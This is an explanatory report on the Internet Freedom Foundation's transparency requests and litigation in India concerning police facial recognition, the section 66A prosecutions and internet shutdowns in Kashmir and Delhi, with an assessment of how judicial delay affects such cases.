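The 2024 figures come from Biometric Update's *India has 170 facial recognition systems, but only a handful are operational*, and the 2026 figures from the tracker's front page, the Internet Freedom Foundation's *Facial Recognition Systems in India*. The number of systems and the total cost did not change in those two years, which strongly suggests that IFF has stopped updating the main database. The entry for DigiYatra, the airport face-scanning scheme, also suggests this, because in May 2026 it still gave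 the status as "Implementation Started" although passengers were already using the scheme widely.

The front page also wrongly describes all 170 systems as "installed". In 2024, more than 85% of them were at the tender stage or another stage before operation. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *Central Level FRT Systems* counts 12 central government systems as installed, but lists six at the tender stage, five being implemented and one in use. The cost figure includes projects that may never go ahead, so it does not measure money spent.

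The total is also a poor measure of how much facial recognition India uses. One entry could be a single office's attendance system or a network covering hundreds of railway stations. Jain told The Hindu Businessline in 2024, after leaving IFF, that some states rank higher partly because they publish more information.

IFF's counts of its own requests are also inconsistent. The monthly figures in *One year of #ProjectPanoptic* (2021) add up to 90 requests, but its summary gives 31 for the year and 62 in total. The summary is probably closer to the truth. It implies that IFF made 31 requests before the launch. Adding 90 to those would give 121 by late 2021, more than the 118 on the front page in 2026. The monthly figures may include requests that IFF did not count as part of the project.

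### The limits of information requests

Other authorities gave IFF less information than Delhi did. MediaNama (2020) reported that the Kolkata Police refused to answer, citing section 24(4) of the RTI Act, which lets states exempt their own intelligence and security organisations. The health ministry confirmed that it was using facial recognition to verify people coming for Covid-19 vaccines, but supplied no guidelines for its use.

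In 2024, IFF filed 511 RTI requests and 68 first appeals across all subjects, and had five cases at the Central Information Commission. It may have had so few cases there because it was satisfied with most replies, but the prospect of waiting more than a year for a hearing could also lead applicants to give up.

These waits are a problem across the country. More than 400,000 appeals and complaints were pending at information commissions in 2025, and the central commission had only three of its eleven members, according to Down To Earth's *20 years of RTI Act*. The Week's *RTI system crumbles* (2025) reported that seven of the 29 commissions had stopped working for some period. The government filled the vacancies at the central commission in December 2025, which should help, but state commissions hear appeals against most police forces. Delay matters especially for surveillance technology,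 because an agency can buy a system, expand it and replace it before a commission orders an answer about the first version.

The November 2025 amendment to section 8(1)(j) created a newer obstacle by removing the conditions on withholding personal information. The government argues that the change brings the RTI Act into line with the fundamental right to privacy. It also says that officials must still release personal details that other laws require them to publish, and that section 8(2) still allows disclosure in the public interest. Transparency campaigners reply that the word "may" in section 8(2) leaves this decision to the body that wants to keep the information secret. They fear officials will use the exemption to hide who was responsible for a decision or who benefited from it.

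The amendment should affect only a small part of IFF's work on facial recognition. Most of IFF's standard questions are about laws, costs, contracts and databases, none of which are personal information. The clearest exception is its request for a list of the people authorised to use the system. Officials could also withhold entire documents because they contain names, although section 10 should prevent this.

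### Who used the findings, and what changed

Researchers and journalists have used IFF's findings. A researcher writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2020) used a home ministry reply to IFF that gave a 2009 Cabinet note as the legal basis for a planned national facial recognition system. The researcher pointed out that a Cabinet note is not a law. Wired's *The Low Threshold for Face Recognition in New Delhi* (2022) drew on the Delhi Police replies, and The Reporters' Collective later cited the 80% threshold in its investigation of railway cameras.

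The replies have also reached the Supreme Court, where in July 2026 the MP A.A. Rahim challenged the use of facial recognition at a Delhi protest. Rahim (2026), in *Writ Petition under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*, attaches RTI replies from 2022 and calls the 80% threshold arbitrary and scientifically unvalidated. The petition does not name IFF, but it dates the reply about the threshold to 25 July 2022, the same date as the replies IFF obtained. It also quotes the police as saying they generally limited the technology to missing persons, heinous crimes and identifying dead bodies, and contrasts this with their use of it at the protest.

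Besides seeking disclosure, IFF demanded in a 2019 legal notice that the Delhi Police stop using facial recognition altogether. By its first-year review, it had conceded that the government was unlikely to accept a ban because agencies had already committed so much money to the technology. A complete ban remained its ideal, but its practical aim became a strict law, which India still does not have, to limit the technology to certain uses and provide for oversight.

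The legal basis that officials give for the Delhi system has changed. In 2020 the police relied on Haldar's case. The News Minute reported that in 2025 the home ministry told Parliament the system operated under a Delhi Police order of 9 June 2022, which allows facial recognition to be used to identify "suspected individuals or known criminals". The police issued this order, which is internal and not a law, 20 days before IFF's appeals were heard, but there is no evidence that the appeals prompted it.

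The Delhi system has grown. In February 2026 the home minister, Amit Shah, opened the latest phase of a network that links about 25,000 cameras, by IFF's estimate. McConvey (2026) reports in *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* that in October the police were planning riot vans equipped with AI and more facial recognition cameras. Rahim's petition asks the Supreme Court to make the police disclose their databases, operating rules and supplier contracts, much of which IFF had already sought through RTI requests.

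## Court cases on speech, internet shutdowns and police surveillance

IFF has worked on cases about a speech law that police kept using after the Supreme Court struck it down, the long internet shutdown in Jammu and Kashmir, and police facial recognition. The Supreme Court largely accepted the arguments against the speech law and part of the case against the shutdown, but officials were slow to comply. None of the facial recognition cases has produced a judgment. IFF was seldom the petitioner and more often provided research, drafting or lawyers to someone else.

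### Section 66A

Section 66A of the Information Technology Act made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to send "grossly offensive" messages online, or false ones meant to annoy. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* in March 2015, before IFF existed. The judges found the section's terms so vague that people could not know what they were allowed to write.

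Police kept registering cases under Section 66A. In 2018 the lawyer Abhinav Sekhri and Apar Gupta searched legal databases for such cases and described them in an IFF working paper, *Section 66A and Other Legal Zombies*. They blamed poor communication more than defiance, since India had no reliable system for telling local police and magistrates that a higher court had struck down an offence.

The People's Union for Civil Liberties (PUCL), a civil rights group and a petitioner in the 2015 case, took these findings back to the Supreme Court with IFF's help. In February 2019 the court told the High Courts to send the 2015 judgment to every district court. It also told the central government to send the judgment to the states, which were to pass it on to their police chiefs.

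This did not solve the problem. IFF and the data group CivicDataLab then built the Zombie Tracker, a website that searched the online records of district courts in 11 states. In March 2021 it showed 745 pending cases under section 66A, and 1,307 cases begun after the court struck the section down. The national figures were probably higher, since the tracker left out most states and any police complaint that had not reached a court.

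PUCL put the tracker's figures before the Supreme Court in a new application. The judges expressed shock in July 2021, and within days the home ministry told the states to stop registering cases and withdraw existing ones. On 12 October 2022 the court went much further than it had in 2019:

- Nobody may be prosecuted under section 66A, and courts must remove it from pending cases.
- Police chiefs and state home secretaries must tell officers not to register new cases.
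- Anyone who publishes the Act and quotes the section must tell readers that it is no longer law.

IFF can reasonably claim some credit because PUCL's applications relied on IFF's research. But PUCL brought the case, and by 2022 the court also had figures the central government had collected from the states.

It is unclear whether prosecutions under section 66A have ended, because there does not seem to have been a nationwide count since the 2022 order. The order did not affect other charges, so a person accused under both section 66A and an obscenity law, for example, would still face trial on the obscenity charge.

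### Kashmir and the right to use the internet

The government cut off phones and the internet in Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019, as it ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, asked the Supreme Court to restore communications so that journalists could work. IFF was not a petitioner. Its clearest contribution to the case was a set of shutdown orders from Bihar obtained under the RTI Act.

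On 10 January 2020, the court held that the Constitution protects people's rights to speak freely and to practise a trade or profession over the internet. The judges expressly left open whether internet access is itself a fundamental right, because no lawyer had argued the point, but many news reports said the court had declared it one.

The judges also held that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely, that any suspension must be proportionate, and that officials must publish their orders so that people can challenge them. A committee must review each suspension every seven working days. The judges told officials to review their own orders and withdraw any that were unlawful, but did not restore the service.

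Slow 2G service returned in stages from January. In April 2020 the Foundation for Media Professionals, a journalists' group that IFF's lawyers assisted, asked the court to order 4G service. It argued that doctors, students and reporters needed faster connections during the pandemic. The government replied that high-speed internet would help militants.

On 11 May 2020 the court declined to order the restoration of 4G and set up a committee to consider the request. India's home secretary, the senior civil servant in the home ministry, led the committee, so the people responsible for the restrictions were judging whether they were necessary. In June the foundation filed a contempt petition, saying the committee had not done its work. The government allowed 4G in two districts in August and restored it everywhere on 5 February 2021, 18 months after the shutdown began. No court ordered the restoration,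 though the litigation may have added pressure.

The foundation later returned to the Supreme Court over secrecy. In February 2024 the judges said officials must publish the orders that follow a review, but not the review committee's deliberations.

### The Delhi shutdowns of 2026

In July 2026 the home ministry repeatedly suspended mobile internet around Jantar Mantar, Delhi's usual protest site. The Cockroach Janta Party (CJP) had been protesting there since 20 June over a leaked medical entrance exam. IFF complained on 20 July that officials had not published any suspension order, as Hindustan Times' *Govt ordered mobile internet shutdown till 6 pm around Jantar Mantar* (2026) reported.

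SFLC.in, not IFF, took the matter to the Delhi High Court. *PIL In Delhi High Court Challenges Internet Shutdown Around Jantar Mantar* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that SFLC.in's petition challenged six orders from 17 to 23 July and asked for suspension orders to be published. The orders covered a radius of about 1.5 kilometres. SFLC.in said they cited public safety and "averting public emergency" without identifying an emergency or explaining why a narrower measure would not be enough. According to The Pioneer's *Plea against Internet shutdown around Jantar Mantar withdrawn from Delhi HC* (2026), the protest ended after the education minister resigned, and internet service returned. SFLC.in withdrew its petition on 27 July, so the court did not decide whether the shutdown was lawful.

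These orders were much more limited in area and time than the Kashmir shutdown, which fits the 2020 judgment. But six orders in seven days can add up to a long suspension, even if no single order looks excessive. If IFF was right that the ministry had not published the orders, the ministry was also ignoring the requirement that matters most to anyone who wants to sue. SFLC.in could describe the orders by 24 July, but that does not mean the ministry had published them.

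The government cut off mobile internet in central Delhi again in October, within a four-kilometre radius, during a protest concerning the Chief Election Commissioner. The shutdown covered about seven times the area of the one in July. Thapliyal (2026), in *PIL In Supreme Court Seeks Scrutiny Of Central Delhi Internet Shutdown*, reported a new petition on 11 October. The court does not appear to have ruled on it yet.

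### Facial recognition in Hyderabad

IFF's first legal step against facial recognition was a legal notice sent in July 2019 to the National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB), demanding that it withdraw its tender for a national facial recognition system. The bureau kept the project but replaced the tender in June 2020 with a version that ruled out connecting the system to CCTV cameras. This addressed part of IFF's complaint, although the bureau had also been hearing from potential bidders.

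In November 2021, IFF joined Amnesty International and the free speech group Article 19 in a campaign to ban facial recognition in Hyderabad, the capital of Telangana. Amnesty International's *Facial Recognition Threatens Your Human Rights* warns that a new police command centre could reportedly process video from up to 600,000 cameras at once, and that police could use these cameras alongside their facial recognition cameras to track people across the city.

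Police stopped and photographed a local activist, S.Q. Masood, in the street in 2021, which gave the campaign a specific incident to challenge. (One court report dates the stop to 2019, but most accounts give 2021.) Masood wrote to the city's police commissioner to ask what law allowed this and who could see the pictures. When no reply came, IFF helped draft a legal notice, which Masood sent on 31 May, according to The Wire, but the police did not respond to that either.

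Masood then filed a petition in the Telangana High Court that IFF had helped prepare. It asked the court to suspend police use of facial recognition because no law authorised it, according to The Hindu's *Plea against use of facial recognition technology*. The court issued notice to the state in January 2022. Anushka Jain, then a lawyer at IFF, told Context (*In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court*) that the case would also help raise public awareness, since most people did not know they were under surveillance.

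The police commissioner, C.V. Anand, denied mass surveillance. In an affidavit that MediaNama (2023) reviewed, he called the software a standalone tool for preventing crime and finding suspects and missing people. The News Minute's *No mass surveillance using facial recognition in Hyderabad, top cop tells HC* reports that officers used the tool on people "moving under suspicious circumstances" or thought likely to be involved in a crime, and compared them with records of offenders, wanted people and missing people.

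This defence relies heavily on the judgement of the officer in the street, who decides what looks suspicious. It also describes how the police use the software, but Masood mainly asked what law lets them use it at all. Under the Supreme Court's privacy test, even limited use needs a legal basis.

The case was pending in early 2023, according to South First's *How Hyderabad Police justified facial recognition surveillance*, and there is no sign of a judgment since. In October 2026, almost five years after the court issued notice, Telangana's police launched a mobile facial recognition app with more than 980,000 photographs, according to *Telangana police launch facial recognition* (2026) in Crow's Nest, a daily digest of surveillance news.

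### The scanning of protesters in Delhi

The CJP protests brought the same question to the Supreme Court. A.A. Rahim, the MP whose petition drew on Delhi Police RTI replies, asked the court to declare indiscriminate biometric surveillance at peaceful gatherings unconstitutional and to stop it until Parliament passes a law. The Pioneer's *Plea in SC against Delhi Police's facial recognition usage at Jantar Mantar* (2026) reports that he also asked for a way for people to see and delete their data, and for an order requiring private companies to delete the data they held.

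Aishe Ghosh, a former student leader, had filed a broader case in the Delhi High Court about constant police filming at the protest site. According to The News Minute, Ghosh alleged that officers recorded people eating, resting and getting medical help, and threatened to send pictures of students to their parents and colleges. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, representing the police, said officers routinely record protests there and called the petition "luxury litigation". The High Court asked whether the police had any written procedure for protest sites.

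On 13 August 2026 the Supreme Court issued notice to the central government and the Delhi Police commissioner on Rahim's petition (Hindustan Times, *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition*, 2026). The court also grouped the petition with Ghosh's (CarbonCopy, *SC to Examine Delhi Police's Use of Facial Recognition Tech During Protests*, 2026). Reports of the hearings do not name IFF as a party or counsel in either case, and its known contribution is indirect, through the RTI replies.

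The police answered five days later in an affidavit, which Roy describes in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. They said the system looked only for people with criminal records and did not keep profiles of everyone at the site. It had identified 2,873 such people between 20 and 26 July, 92 of them linked to more than ten cases each. Mehta added in court that officers check a match in the field before acting on it, according to LiveLaw (2026).

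To find people with records, the software must scan the face of everyone who passes the camera and compare it with the database. The claim that the system targets only people with records therefore needs qualifying, even if the police delete the images of those who do not match. Rahim's lawyer, Menaka Guruswamy, told the judges that the police in fact collected all the pictures. The affidavit also does not remove the need for a law.

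According to LiveLaw's live report of the same hearing, on 18 August, Chief Justice Surya Kant said the constitutional question was for the court to decide but suggested that a committee might give an opinion first. This approach is better for the petitioners than the one in the 4G case, where the court left the decision itself to officials. No later order on facial recognition has been found, nor any interim order stopping its use.

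### IFF's own petitions and legal notices

IFF has been the petitioner in a few cases, with mixed results. In December 2018 the home ministry authorised ten agencies to intercept and decrypt information on any computer. IFF asked the Supreme Court to strike down the legal powers behind the order, arguing that officials approve surveillance requests from other officials with no judge involved. The court issued notice in January 2019, and the case is still pending almost eight years later.

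In March 2019, police in several cities in Gujarat banned PUBG, a popular online shooting game, and arrested people for playing it. IFF asked the Gujarat High Court to overturn the bans, but the court dismissed the petition the following month.

Sometimes a legal notice seems to have been enough to resolve a dispute without a lawsuit. In early 2022 Indian internet users found they could not reach the website of VLC, a free media player. In October IFF helped VideoLAN, the French non-profit behind VLC, send the government a legal notice demanding a copy of the blocking order and a hearing. The notice probably helped, because the government unblocked the website in November, within about six weeks of receiving it, after the site had been unavailable for months. VideoLAN did not win a ruling that would protect other websites from being blocked in the same way.

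IFF's most recent case concerned its own account on X. In early November 2026, IFF and SFLC.in learned of requests, apparently from the Delhi Police, for X to take down their posts and accounts. One request covered 40 web addresses, including three entire accounts. It also targeted posts about the dispute by 16 other people, according to Jha's *Imposter misused Delhi Police name to get IFF, SFLC handles blocked*. Deccan Chronicle's *X Tells Delhi HC Takedown Requests in Delhi Police’s Name Were Fraudulent* (2026) reported that the notices gave X three hours to remove certain posts. The government had introduced the same limit for official orders that February.

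Both groups went to the Delhi High Court. They argued that police cannot investigate criminal defamation without a magistrate's order, and that removing whole accounts was disproportionate. On 6 November X told the court that the removal requests were fake. An impostor had sent them through X's online form in the name of a senior police officer, according to *X says police order demanding removal of Indian free-speech groups’ accounts* (Daily Maverick, 2026). *Imposter, not Delhi Police, tried to shut down IFF handle* (Mishra, 2026) reported that X had not acted on the requests and had complained to the police. X's lawyer said that the accounts would stay up, and the judge closed the case.

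The early reports that the Delhi Police had tried to silence IFF were therefore wrong, at least on X's account. The petitions were still useful because SFLC.in had already asked both X and the police whether the notices were genuine and had received no answer. But since the notices were fake, the court had no reason to decide whether real ones with the same wording would be lawful.

### Does delay let the government win?

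Critics of the Indian courts argue that a government does not need to win a case if the judges take long enough to decide it. The constitutional lawyer Gautam Bhatia has called this "judicial evasion", in which a court, by not ruling, leaves the government's action in force without having to defend it. The record on surveillance and shutdowns fits this criticism well. A shutdown usually ends before a court can rule on it, and a later ruling cannot undo the weeks people spent offline. Police forces can spend years expanding a facial recognition system while a petition is pending, which makes it more expensive and awkward for judges to stop them later.

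A court case can do some good before judgment, most directly through interim relief. In March 2024 the Supreme Court suspended a government fact-checking unit that could label online news about the central government false and put platforms under pressure to remove it. The court acted the day after the government set up the unit, so the unit did almost no harm before the Bombay High Court struck down the rule behind it that September. IFF's lawyers assisted the Association of Indian Magazines in one of the cases that led to the High Court's ruling.

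Litigation can also force officials to disclose information. The government had blocked Tanul Thakur's satirical website about dowries, and IFF, which supported his case, had failed to get the blocking order through the RTI Act. In May 2022 the Delhi High Court told the government to give Thakur a copy of the order and a hearing. IFF counted this among its positive outcomes for the year, although three years after Thakur sued, the court had not ordered the government to unblock the site.

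The disclosures in the facial recognition cases have been smaller. The Delhi Police had announced the figure of 2,873 matches before they gave it to the Supreme Court. Their affidavit added some detail and committed them to a version of events that the petitioners can challenge. Rahim is still asking for the contracts and databases.

A slow case may also be better than a quick defeat. The Gujarat High Court rejected IFF's petition on PUBG in about a month, and a Supreme Court judgment upholding facial recognition would be much harder to overcome than the present uncertainty. That risk is a reason for lawyers to choose their cases carefully, but it doesn't help the people whose faces police are scanning now. The argument for slow litigation is convincing where a court has suspended the disputed measure, as with the fact-checking unit. It is much weaker for facial recognition, because police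 have kept using the technology and the petitioners have so far gained little except information.
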